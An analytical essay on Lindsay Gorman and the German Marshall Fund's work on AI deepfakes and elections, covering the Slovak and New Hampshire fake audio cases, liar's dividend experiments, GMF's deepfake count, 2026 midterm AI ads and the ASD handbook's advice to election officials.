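# Lindsay Gorman and the German Marshall Fund on AI deepfakes and elections

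## How AI fakes can harm an election, in Gorman's account

Lindsay Gorman is a technology policy researcher at the German Marshall Fund of the United States (GMF), a Washington think tank that works mainly on relations between the US and Europe. She trained as a physicist at Princeton and Stanford. According to her official GMF biography, *Lindsay Gorman*, she has also founded and run a technology consulting firm, advised Senator Mark Warner, and worked in the White House under Joe Biden, where she advised on new technologies and their implications for security and democracy. At the start of 2024 she was a senior fellow at the Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD), GMF's initiative on foreign interference in democracies. She is now managing director of GMF's Technology Program, a post also listed in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Lindsay Gorman*.

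*The ASD AI Election Security Handbook* (Gorman and Levine, 2024) is Gorman's fullest account of what AI could do to an election. She and David Levine, then ASD's senior fellow for elections integrity, wrote it for US election officials nine months before the presidential vote. They think AI amplifies problems that election offices already had, rather than posing a new kind of threat. Conditions were already poor, since almost a third of the US electorate still falsely believed that the 2020 presidential election had been stolen.

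Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video resembling real material. A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video made or altered with AI. People mostly use the word for imitations of real people made without their consent, but GMF's count of election deepfakes also includes openly artificial campaign material. The liar's dividend, a phrase from the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, is the benefit a person gets from dismissing real evidence as an AI fake. Perception hacking means damaging trust by making people believe that an attack on an election succeeded, whether or not it did.

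### Misleading voters

The most direct harm comes from a fake that voters believe. It might give them false information about where to vote, or make a candidate appear to say something damaging. To have an effect, the fake has to be convincing, reach a lot of people, arrive too late for an effective rebuttal, and lead some of those people to change what they do. Gorman and Levine stress timing and place, warning that a single well-timed image or recording in a critical jurisdiction could affect turnout, the running of the election, confidence in it, or even the outcome.

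Their main example comes from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, an audio recording began to circulate on social media. Michal Šimečka, the leader of the party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to be discussing with the journalist Monika Tódová how his party would rig the vote. The conversation was fabricated with AI. Slovak fact-checkers tried to debunk it, but Gorman and Levine write that millions had by then heard it on Facebook, TikTok and Telegram. They give no figure, and millions would be a very large share of Slovakia's population of about 5.4 million.

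The Slovak case is good evidence that someone made a plausible fake, released it late, and reached many voters before the correction did, but it is not good evidence that the clip changed the result. Progressive Slovakia lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, by about five percentage points, a big gap for one recording to open in two days. Some commentators called this the first election swung by a deepfake. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, who examined the case for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* in 2024, rejected that reading as too simple and put more weight on the political conditions that had made Slovak voters receptive to disinformation. Still, nobody has shown that the clip had no effect.

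Four months later, on Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters began to get automated calls in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The message included one of Biden's pet phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey". As quoted in KSL's *Fake Joe Biden robocall urges New Hampshire voters not to vote*, it asked Democrats to save their vote for November because voting on Tuesday would only help Donald Trump. In fact, people who vote in a January primary can still vote in November. The call therefore did both things Gorman and Levine describe, attributing false words to a candidate and misleading voters about voting.

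Up to 25,000 voters received the call, according to an estimate used by the Alliance for Securing Democracy. The caller had also faked the number on the recipients' screens. CyberScoop's *New Hampshire robocall kicks off era of AI-enabled election disinformation* (2024) reported that the number belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic party who was working on a campaign to get Biden's supporters to write in his name, which wasn't on the ballot. She learned of the calls when confused voters called her. Her side emailed supporters, alerted reporters and went straight to contacts in the state attorney general's office, which announced an investigation the next day.

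Gorman commented on the call while its origin was still unknown. She told NBC News that the rhythm of the speech sounded unnatural and robotic, especially near the end, and that this is one sign of faked audio. According to NBC News Clone's *Fake Biden robocall telling Democrats not to vote*, a reworked copy of the broadcaster's report, she added that such signs don't last. She said odd eye movements, for instance, used to be a good way to spot a fake video until developers fixed some of them, and she compared detection to a game of cat and mouse. She told CyberScoop that the incident was "predictable and predicted" and that she highly doubted it would be the last.

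The man behind the call was Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had done paid work for Dean Phillips, Biden's challenger in the primary. Phillips's campaign had already told reporters that it had no part in the call, as Fortune (2024) reported. Kramer admitted his role in February 2024 and said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, said Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, the company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

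In a statement that the Alliance for Securing Democracy issued with the handbook, Gorman said generative AI was "democratizing the ability to create realistic fake calls, videos, and images". The fake Biden call supports her well on this point, since a consultant and a magician produced a passable imitation of him for $150. It doesn't show that such fakes affect voting. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate, and CyberScoop judged at the time that the call's impact on voting was unclear. Biden was also hard to imitate convincingly because voters had heard him speak for decades. CyberScoop pointed out that a clumsy imitation of an obscure candidate for state office might fool more people, since fewer of them would know the real voice.

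By 2026 the practice had moved from anonymous callers to official campaigns. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, released a video in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, seems to read his old social media posts aloud. He had written the posts but never recorded the reading, and The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) noted that the words "AI Generated" appeared in tiny type in a corner. The campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman in Georgia, went further and attributed words to Senator Jon Ossoff that he never said. In its video, described by The Express Tribune (2026), Ossoff seems to say that he voted to keep the government shut and wouldn't know whether this hurt farmers, because he had only seen a farm on Instagram.

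Fakes of candidates speaking have appeared repeatedly, but large effects on voters remain a prediction. *AI and Elections*, R Street Institute's preview of the 2026 midterms, says AI had far less impact in 2024 than people had feared, but warns that better tools could make 2026 different.

### False evidence after the count

Gorman and Levine spend more space on what happens after voting ends, and this is the more original part of their account. They argue that attempts to overturn the 2020 election failed because there was no evidence of fraud and because enough officials and judges of both parties were willing to uphold the results. Challenges after the 2022 midterms failed for the same reasons. Generative AI threatens the first defence because anyone can now fabricate evidence of fraud.

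A losing candidate who disputes the result is the obvious user of AI fakes. Most of the election-denying candidates who lost in 2022 conceded soon afterwards, but some didn't, and their claims failed for lack of proof. A candidate in the same position could now present a fabricated recording or photograph as proof.

Local officials could do so too. In the US, the law requires many of them to certify results, meaning to declare them final, and gives them no discretion. Some refused or delayed in 2022 to protest supposed fraud, and courts quickly stopped them. Fake images would give such officials something to cite. Gorman and Levine also raise the possibility that a judge or an election official might cancel a legitimate result based on faked material. They think public trust might not recover fully even if the truth came out.

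Fakes could also feed false claims about voting machines. In 2020 the most widespread fraud claim was that someone had compromised Dominion's machines. In 2022 activists again campaigned against voting machines, often to force a hand count, which tends to be slower and less accurate. A fake video could seem to show tampering or make an ordinary paper jam look sinister. Gorman and Levine worry about legislators as well as voters, since a convincing fake might persuade elected officials to change the law.

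All of this is prediction. The refusals to concede or certify and the attacks on machines happened without AI, and Gorman and Levine cite no case in which a fabricated recording played a part. The 2024 election was a weak test of the idea because the losing presidential candidate conceded the next day.

There is also reason to doubt that fake evidence would add much. Tens of millions of people came to believe the 2020 election was stolen without any good evidence, so it's not obvious that they needed a convincing video. Fabricated evidence would matter most in court, where the lack of evidence was decisive before, but there the other side can ask where a recording came from and who made it. The scenario seems most plausible in the days after an election, when a county board has to vote on certification before anyone has had time to check the evidence.

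AI fakes could also be used for perception hacking, which means making people believe that an attack on an election has worked. Gorman and Levine think this belief could do more damage than any attack. They expect AI to help hackers, but they consider it unlikely that AI-assisted attacks would stop people voting or corrupt the count in places that use paper ballots, keep track of who handles them and audit the results afterwards. An attacker could do harm without getting into a voting system by convincingly claiming to have done so, and a fabricated screen recording might make that claim convincing.

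David Becker, who leads the Center for Election Innovation and Research, made a similar point about the New Hampshire call in Fortune. He found it hard to tell whether the caller wanted to keep people from voting or to wear down their sense of what is true. People who spread such lies, he said, "just need to convince us that there is no truth".

Warnings about AI and elections can produce the same distrust if they are alarming enough. Gorman and Levine are aware of this risk and ask officials to speak openly about new threats without "catastrophizing them". They also stress that there is no evidence that anyone has ever used a technical weakness to alter the outcome of a US election.

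### Wearing down election offices

Two of the harms in the handbook directly affect election workers, and the first is harassment. Just before the 2022 midterms, the FBI warned of high levels of violent threats against election workers in seven states. After the vote, Bill Gates, a supervisor in Maricopa County, Arizona (not the Microsoft founder), had to move to an undisclosed location. Such threats are already causing election workers to quit. Gorman and Levine expect that AI could produce an endless supply of material that sexualises officials or shows them in a bad light, which others could use to harass them.

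The second harm is that AI can overwhelm election offices with requests for public records, which doesn't require fooling anyone. Members of the public can already request these records, and requests have risen sharply since 2020, largely because prominent election deniers encouraged them. Before the 2022 midterms, they took staff time away from preparing for the election, although officials mostly kept this from becoming a crisis. A language model can write and send any number of requests, each a little different. Gorman and Levine compare the result to a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a website with so much traffic that it stops working. Staff at a small county office can't easily dismiss a request as fake, because one written by a machine may still be valid.

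Here too, the surge and the threats are documented, but AI's part in them is a forecast. The forecast about records requests looks more likely of the two to come true, because a person with a grudge could produce the requests with a chatbot, without technical skill, a convincing imitation or an audience.

### Dismissing true evidence as fake

In the handbook's only sentence on the liar's dividend, Gorman and Levine say that malign actors could cast doubt on the evidence that supports trust in US elections by calling it an AI fake. One can imagine a candidate saying this about security footage of an uneventful ballot count. Researchers have tested this part of the account more carefully than any other.

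For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In two experiments, some participants watched a video of the remarks and others read a transcript. The other three experiments used only text.

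In most of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a false claim from the politician that the story was misinformation or, for the videos, a deepfake. One version of this claim appealed to general uncertainty. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) paraphrases it for general readers as "you can't know what's true these days". The other version blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally. Finally, participants rated how far they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

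When a scandal was reported in text, politicians gained support by lying about it. Across the experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations on average and the appeal to supporters by 0.21, which political psychologists would call a small to medium effect. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read the false claim. The claims raised support among independents and even among supporters of the other party.

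Lying mostly failed to raise support when the scandal was on video. The appeal to uncertainty had no significant effect in either experiment. The appeal to supporters had no significant effect in February 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022.

That last result is hard to interpret. It may reflect timing or recruitment, since the researchers ran the later experiment just after the midterms, when partisan feeling was high, and found its participants through a different survey company. But awareness of deepfakes had also grown, and the share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments. If greater awareness explains the result, the protection that video offered was temporary.

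The published evidence supports the liar's dividend in general but only weakly supports the version that Gorman and Levine fear, in which people dismiss real recordings. It also doesn't establish how much AI contributes to the effect. When Schiff and colleagues compared the appeal to uncertainty with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation, the appeal did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Politicians denied things long before deepfakes, and a good part of the dividend may just be the usual benefit of denial. The experiments also dealt with politicians' embarrassing remarks, so they don't show whether people would dismiss an audit or footage of a ballot count as easily. All the data date from before realistic AI video became cheap.

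The experiments also didn't test audio on its own, though both the Slovak and the New Hampshire fakes were audio. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) offers limited evidence from a later case. It looked at public reactions in Sudan after a man named Ardol tweeted that AI had made a damaging recording, which investigations showed was authentic. Most of the people whose reactions it analysed rejected his claim, so the liar's dividend was small in his case. They thought the recording had too many insider jokes and too much local slang for AI to have made it. That was a judgement about what the software could do at the time, and it may not hold as the software improves.

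## What GMF's count of election deepfakes shows

Cases like the Slovak recording show what a fake can do, but not how common fakes are. A team at the German Marshall Fund (GMF) tried to find out by counting them, and published the results as an online map called *Spitting Images*. GMF credits Gorman with leading the project and four colleagues with collecting the data.

### How a fake gets onto the map

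The count starts on September 1, 2023, about a month before the Slovak election. It covers AI-made images, audio and video, alone or combined, but not text. It therefore would not include the flood of AI-written records requests that Gorman and Levine feared.

GMF counts a deepfake as "election-related" if it uses a politician's likeness, if a candidate or party made or spread it, or if it deals directly with candidates, parties, elections or how elections are run. The deepfake can date from weeks or months before or after the vote. This definition is broad enough to include both a forged confession and a flattering cartoon that a party makes of its own leader.

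The fake must also have drawn attention. The team includes it if it spread widely enough to get international news coverage or a fact-check. If only a small or local outlet reported it, the team tries to trace the original and looks for a second source, such as another outlet, an academic study or an expert. The team does most of its monitoring through Google news alerts for countries holding national elections. It also uses the AI Incident Database (a public list of harms involving AI), research from the security company Check Point, and suggestions from the public. It relies mainly on English-language media, with some examples in other languages.

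GMF counts fakes as one instance if they push the same story at about the same time. A single clip therefore adds as much to the total as a series of fifty.

The team mostly relies on journalists, fact-checkers, academics and other experts to establish that something is a deepfake, rather than testing files itself, according to *Adaptation and Innovation* (Linzer, Zommer and Vesteinsson, 2025). That study, for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, compared eight projects that track political uses of AI. GMF chose this approach partly because the team didn't want to publicise harmful material that wasn't already public. For instance, GMF includes sexual deepfakes of politicians in its count but doesn't link to them or to articles that do.

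GMF notes in an entry when people dispute whether AI was involved, and deletes the entry if the material turns out to be authentic. That is sensible for a list of deepfakes, but it means researchers can't use the map to study the liar's dividend, because GMF removes real recordings that politicians falsely call fake. A database at Purdue University keeps such cases. Its creators include Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, one of the researchers behind the liar's dividend experiments.

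### The results

About a year into the project, the team had found 133 deepfakes in 30 countries on five continents, according to GMF's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings*. Of the elections held since autumn 2023, 39% had a significant deepfake campaign. AI-generated audio appeared in 69% of instances, video in 55% and images in 20%, and 44% combined more than one type.

The shares for audio (69%), video (55%) and images (20%) add up to 144% because a video with a cloned voice counts as both audio and video. Subtracting the 44% that mixed types removes the double counting and leaves 100%, though this works only if almost nothing combined all three types. Out of 133 instances, about 92 had audio, 73 had video, 27 had images and 59 mixed types.

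GMF calls audio the most popular tool, but much of this audio came with a video. Most of the instances that mixed media combined audio and video, and if all of them did, only about 33 instances were audio alone. The best-known cases, the Slovak and New Hampshire fakes, were audio alone, so they are not typical of the collection.

GMF says that many instances, especially the images, were "not necessarily believable" and that artistic campaign promotion was as much a feature of AI use as the intent to deceive. For example, NPR (2024) reported that the Indonesian party Golkar used AI to recreate Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, in a video endorsing its candidates, which its deputy chairman posted on X. Viewers could hardly have thought he was alive. GMF's published results don't show how many of the 133 instances were meant to deceive.

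### What the count misses

Many of the fakes spread first through WhatsApp groups rather than public posts, so a count built on news reports can include them only after somebody passes a copy to a journalist or fact-checker. NPR met a trader at a bazaar in Jaipur, India, whose friends had been forwarding him AI-generated memes on WhatsApp, and most exchanges like these leave no public trace.

Opinium surveyed UK voters for the think tank Demos just before the local and devolved elections of May 2026. Cooke (2026) reported that 30% said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated material about a candidate or politician online in the run-up, and 16% said they had seen such material more than five times. People may misremember or mistake real footage for fake, so the poll doesn't measure actual exposure. But it does suggest that many people can see such material even when only a handful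 of episodes are reported.

Requiring news coverage also distorts comparisons between countries. GMF found 36 deepfakes related to the US elections of 2024 and only four related to the UK's. Some of that gap is probably real, since the US has about five times as many people and its presidential campaign lasted well over a year, while the UK's official campaign took six weeks. But the world's media follow American politics closely, so a fake of a US candidate is much more likely to get international coverage than a fake of a British one. The English-language focus can't explain the gap between the US and the UK, but it matters more for places like Indonesia, where a fake can be famous locally and never reach an English-language outlet.

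For the same reason, some of the 61% of elections in which GMF found no deepfakes may have had fakes that the outlets it followed didn't report.

The count also does not measure influence. A clip that reached millions counts the same as one that only a fact-checker noticed. GMF describes the impact of many instances as varying and uncertain.

### Other counts

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Zürich, published a broader survey, *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), which counts 215 incidents and covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. IPIE's researchers searched global media for every reported political use of generative AI, from deepfakes to the targeting of particular voters.

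IPIE found incidents in 80% of the countries, about double GMF's 39%. The two figures don't conflict, because IPIE included more kinds of use and left out uncompetitive elections. IPIE's results suggest GMF's list leans towards the US. According to the summary in CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, IPIE found 30 incidents each in the US and India. The US therefore made up 14% of IPIE's incidents, compared with 27% of GMF's.

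CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, mistakenly describes all 215 incidents as deepfake disinformation. According to its own summary, 38% of the incidents involving national parties and candidates were beneficial, and some of them made campaigns more accessible to voters. The original source was unidentified in 46% of all incidents. Foreign actors were involved in 20%, always for harmful purposes.

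Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 cases that the magazine WIRED collected during the 2024 elections and found no deceptive intent in 39 of them, according to CIVICUS. If GMF's list had the same proportion, about 66 of its 133 instances would be deceptive. That is only a guess, because WIRED chose its cases differently.

News coverage probably makes election deepfakes as a whole look more harmful than they are. A research team at New York University told Linzer and colleagues that most of the harmful uses in its archive had already been in the news, while its own searches mainly found harmless ones. The Purdue researchers found a surprising amount of satire and material that flattered candidates.

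None of the projects in that study could look up what had circulated, because X had ended free access to its data in 2023 and Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for following posts on its platforms, in 2024. The public sent in very few examples when invited to. GMF's team regarded its global reach as its main success and worried less about whether it had enough cases. Global reach is a reasonable aim for a collection of examples, which can show lawmakers the range of things a rule would have to cover, but a collection built that way gives little basis for percentages.

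Interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India for *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) also raise doubts about the category itself. Indian influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, because hiding it carried legal risks and could hurt their reputations. Fact-checkers and officials in Taiwan were more concerned about attempts to make an opinion look more widespread than it was. AI helps by rewording one message many times so that the copies seem to come from different people. Daepp and colleagues consider such gains in efficiency a bigger risk than realistic fakes. GMF's map leaves out most of this activity because it is text.

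### Were the fears for 2024 overblown?

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that people overestimated AI's influence on the 2024 elections because they overestimated how easy it is to change anybody's vote.

They base much of their case on research into ordinary campaigning. Kalla and Broockman, two political scientists, combined 40 field experiments on advertising and campaign contact in US general elections and found that the average effect on candidate choice was zero. They then ran nine new experiments and found the same average. Another team's eight-month social media advertising campaign, aimed at two million persuadable voters, changed turnout only slightly. In a third study, removing political ads from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election had no detectable effect on turnout or on views of the candidates.

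Simon and Altay give two reasons for these results. Most people come to an election with long-held loyalties and shift their views only slightly when they learn something new. Messages also have trouble reaching people, who already have more to read and watch than they have time for. AI makes messages cheaper to produce but does little to overcome either obstacle. Simon and Altay think that politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more in 2024. They also worry that the focus on AI draws attention away from threats such as voter disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials, and that alarm about AI could reduce trust in elections.

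The data from 2024 mostly fit this account. Meta found that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers examined on its platforms, although this is the company's own figure. Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* covers a report in which researchers found no conclusive evidence that AI content had altered the result of any major election.

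I think the best reply accepts most of this but questions the test. Linzer and colleagues point out that people defined AI's "impact" so strictly that almost nothing short of an overturned result would have counted. They add that a list of separate incidents can't capture a gradual loss of trust. Adrienne Goldstein of GMF told them that AI content had clearly had an impact in specific cases outside the US. The US also avoided the long, contested count in which Gorman and Levine most feared faked evidence, because Donald Trump won quickly.

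Advertising may also be the wrong comparison. Viewers know that an ad is meant to win their vote, but a forged recording, if people believe it, works more like a leaked scandal. As Daepp and colleagues note, single pieces of information have ruined political careers. The average effect of zero also comes from general elections, where most voters follow party loyalty. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so a fake might sway more voters.

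Better technology weakens the sceptical case less than it might seem. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports a Utah Valley University study in which deepfakes moved opinion about as much as real media and were rated at least as credible. But if real political media barely change votes, equally persuasive deepfakes would barely change them either.

Simon and Altay have the better evidence on whether deepfakes changed votes on a large scale in 2024. They have much less evidence on what a good fake could do in a close race or during a disputed count, because there were so few chances to observe this in 2024.

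### The 2026 midterms

GMF's tracker is of little use for studying election deepfakes after 2024. In June 2026 the page promised continuous updates, but it still listed a total of 133 and described the 2024 elections as upcoming. The team may have added entries to the map without changing the total, but the published results cover 2023 and 2024.

The closest thing to a running count for the midterms came from the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of academics who track political advertising. They looked for ads that disclosed AI use, followed news reports, and had staff check ads that looked AI-made. By May 2026 they had found 33 such ads. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) reports at least 164 by early September, and *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports 220 by mid-October. In the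 September count, 69% of the ads carried no disclaimer about AI.

Spending on AI-generated campaign ads rose from about $20 million in May to $137 million in October. After the vote, the journalism institute Poynter put it at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

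The multiple exaggerates the growth because the 2024 baseline was only about $50,000. The Wesleyan totals also include ads that AI merely enhanced. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* reports that an ad for Harry Dunn, a Democrat running for Congress in Maryland, contained one brief AI-generated shot of men in suits tossing golden basketballs. But the Wesleyan Media Project says it certainly missed some ads, since no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI. Even so, paid AI advertising went from almost nothing to a normal campaign expense in two years.

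Many of the ads were obviously artificial. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group, showed the Texas Democrat James Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. Tuquero (2026) found that the group's ads misled in more ordinary ways, by exaggerating his positions or cutting his words short. Talarico had said that the southern border should have a giant welcome mat and a lock on the door, and one ad included only the part about the mat. A viewer could know that the video was AI-made and still get a false idea of his policy. In the Republican primary in Kentucky's 4th district, one ad showed Representative Thomas Massie holding hands with two left-wing Democrats, while ads supporting Massie showed his opponent abandoning Trump in a foxhole.

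Democrats used AI too, but by October most were avoiding it and attacking Republicans for using it. One of Talarico's ads carried the line "Made by humans, not AI" (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*).

Talarico was also the target of a fake closer to those Gorman and Levine had warned about. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused him of sexual abuse. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day, before X suspended the account. The analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a similar lie about Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, in 2024.

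Chatbots then repeated the claim, as Jessica Brandt describes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026). The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim, and AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention it. Brandt attributes this to how little reliable outlets had published about the accusation by then, which left the systems with mostly the fake to draw on. She thinks the chatbots made the lie more credible by presenting it as an answer. No one knows how many voters asked such a question, and the 850,000 viewers could have been anywhere in the world. If GMF had logged the episode under its rules, it would have counted the video once and left out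 the chatbots' answers because they were text.

In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) called Talarico one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. Talarico won, and the Republicans, who had paid for most of the AI ads, suffered heavy losses. Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

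The result is evidence that heavy AI advertising can't rescue a party in a bad year. It's weaker evidence that the ads had no effect, since Talarico might have won by more without them. Measuring their effect would require field experiments like those Kalla and Broockman collected, with AI ads in place of ordinary ones.

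## What Gorman and Levine advised, and what was done

Gorman and Levine wrote their handbook for the local officials who run US elections. They describe the typical official as a white woman over 50 who earns more than $40,000, has no college degree, and is less likely than past officials to have long experience. The job grew to include public relations and legal analysis after the 2000 election, cybersecurity after 2016, and public health advice in 2020, often with little or no extra money. *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* (2023), published by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reports that nearly half of US election offices have at most one full-time employee and nearly a third have none.

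Levine was once elections director of Ada County, Idaho, and most of the advice is practical. Six of the eleven recommendations concern training and planning, three concern cybersecurity and two concern new technology.

### Training and planning

The first three recommendations are about finding help. In 2016, hackers affiliated with the Russian government got into Illinois's voter registration database. The state responded by hiring "cyber navigators", security experts who each cover part of the state and assess risks with its local offices. Gorman and Levine want other states to do the same and add people who understand AI. They also want offices to train staff to recognise fraudulent messages and to check the output of AI tools. Third, they suggest that each office form a working group with local police, emergency managers, companies and computer specialists. Levine held regular meetings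 of this kind before elections in Ada County.

They also recommend rehearsing attacks through either a mock election or a tabletop exercise. In a mock election, an office invites friendly hackers to attack its systems, for instance with AI-written phishing emails, which trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. A tabletop exercise is cheaper because it involves no actual attack. Officials hear a scenario and say what each of them would do. If the scenario is a fake video of workers destroying ballots, they may discover that nobody knows who should call the local television station. Arizona had just held an exercise on AI threats, and Michigan planned one for spring 2024.

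To handle the flood of records requests, Gorman and Levine suggest a public reading room, online or in the office, that holds the most requested documents, lists common questions and explains why some records aren't public. Anyone who couldn't find a document there would fill in a request form for staff to review. This should reduce ordinary repeat requests, but it is a weak defence against AI. The Brennan Center points out that offices now save time by sharing answers to identical requests, which stops working when software words every request differently and spreads them over many topics. Gorman and Levine also propose a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, but they would put it on the reading room, where bots could do little harm because the documents are already public.

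The remaining recommendation in this group is for election officials to become a trusted source before anything goes wrong, by getting to know reporters and showing people how an election works. The handbook includes talking points, which Gorman and Levine refined at a private roundtable in December 2023. In them, an official explains what generative AI is, says what the office is doing about it, and then invites voters to visit, call, or check the office's website before sharing a claim about cheating.

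The talking points are also meant to keep warnings about AI from damaging trust, a risk that already worried some officials. David Triplett, the elections manager of Ramsey County, Minnesota, asked in the Brennan Center's brief whether "all this talk about AI's power is fueling even more paranoia". To avoid this, Gorman and Levine would give voters something useful to do about the threat.

That is sensible, but their wording can still alarm people. One talking point has the official call AI a "super-charged cybersecurity threat", and none mentions paper ballots or audits, the most reassuring facts available. When the Alliance for Securing Democracy announced the handbook, it spoke of "unprecedented threats", although the handbook treats AI as amplifying old ones. Nobody seems to have tested whether hearing the talking points makes voters trust elections more or less.

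### Cybersecurity

Gorman and Levine expect AI to help hackers mainly by improving phishing. A foreign attacker could pose as a state official and email a county office in English free of the mistakes that used to give such messages away. Phishing has worked against election offices before. In 2016, Russian military intelligence attacked an election technology company and then, posing as that company, emailed malicious software to 122 local officials. The Brennan Center notes that the hackers breached two county election departments, though there is no evidence that they affected the count.

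Most of the advice here is standard. Offices should use passphrases made of several words, never reuse a password, and turn on multifactor authentication. This requires something besides the password, such as a code from a phone, so a thief who has only the password can't log in.

The advice on web addresses responds more directly to AI. Anyone can register a .com or .org address, but the federal government verifies who is behind a .gov address. This matters more now that AI can produce a good copy of an official website, because voters can no longer expect a fake to look amateurish. When Gorman and Levine wrote, only 25% of election websites used .gov, even though the federal government had dropped the registration fee. They suggested that states make .gov addresses compulsory for these sites, and noted that Ohio had required .gov or .us addresses since 2019. The address helps only voters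 who look at it and know what it means.

Gorman and Levine advise election offices to keep paper voter registration cards where staff can reach them quickly. In most states, election workers check a mail ballot by comparing the signature on its envelope with a digital copy on file. Ransomware, which locks a computer system until the victim pays, can make those copies unavailable. This reportedly happened in Hall County, Georgia, in 2020. Workers there could still check signatures against the cards, but pulling them by hand slowed the work. An office with its cards in deep storage would face a longer delay, and Gorman and Levine worry that people would exploit it to discredit the result.

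### Could AI-assisted hackers change the count?

Gorman and Levine thought this was unlikely because of paper ballots and audits. They worried more about systems connected to a network, such as voter registration databases and the modems some places use to send in results.

AI has become much better at hacking since then. In 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find software weaknesses that even experienced people would miss. At first it gave access only to selected companies and infrastructure operators. Derek Tisler of the Brennan Center, writing in The Fulcrum's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks*, called the danger to elections different in degree but not in kind. Some security experts who had used Mythos agreed and said a human researcher could have found the same flaws. Tisler reported that experts expected similar tools to become widely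 available, and stronger models have followed.

The judgement about the count still holds, because hackers can't alter marks on paper through a network, however skilled they are. Nearly every vote now leaves a paper record, with Louisiana the main exception. In 2016, voters cast about a quarter of all votes on paperless systems.

But paper protects the count only if somebody checks it. According to the Brennan Center, eight states required no audit after an election in 2022, and only 33 required workers to check a sample of ballots by hand. Just five required risk-limiting audits, which use statistics to choose a sample large enough to confirm the winner.

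Gorman and Levine also thought AI-assisted attacks were unlikely to prevent voting, and better hacking tools weaken that claim more. A voter whose name is missing from the registration list has no marked ballot as a backup. But states require other backups, such as printed voter lists and pre-printed ballots, so an attack would more likely cause queues and confusion than stop an election. Tisler also notes that amateurs may soon be able to carry out attacks that once required a government. The risk is greatest for small election offices, which a foreign intelligence service might never have targeted.

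### What the handbook leaves out

The last two recommendations are longer-term. One is to try out technology that records where an image came from. The other is to write rules for the office's own use of AI, covering what data staff may enter into public chatbots, how they review text that AI helped write, and where they report suspicious messages. For example, an office might use AI to draft a voter guide, but a person must check it for errors.

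Gorman and Levine ask much less of anyone else. They want states to fund or share expertise, and they say content authentication would work better if technology companies adopted it widely. They don't propose a law against deepfakes, mandatory labels for political ads, or a duty for platforms to remove anything. They mention platforms mostly as background, saying that platforms have enforced similar standards unevenly.

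Gorman appears to have said little else in public on these subjects. Gorman (2023), a press item titled *Lindsay Gorman says context is "really important" in differentiating AI-generated images*, is about recognising fakes. A manual for county officials would not be expected to argue for an act of Congress, so the lack of such an argument does not imply opposition to regulation. However, an official who followed every recommendation would still have no way to get a fake taken down.

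### Federal support shrank

Five of the eleven recommendations refer officials to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that had helped protect elections since 2018. CISA offered training, security checks and .gov addresses, and Gorman and Levine suggested it as a possible partner for mock elections. On Election Day in 2024, it ran a war room to exchange information with state and local officials. The day before the 2026 vote, the New York Times expected the agency to be "largely absent", as quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

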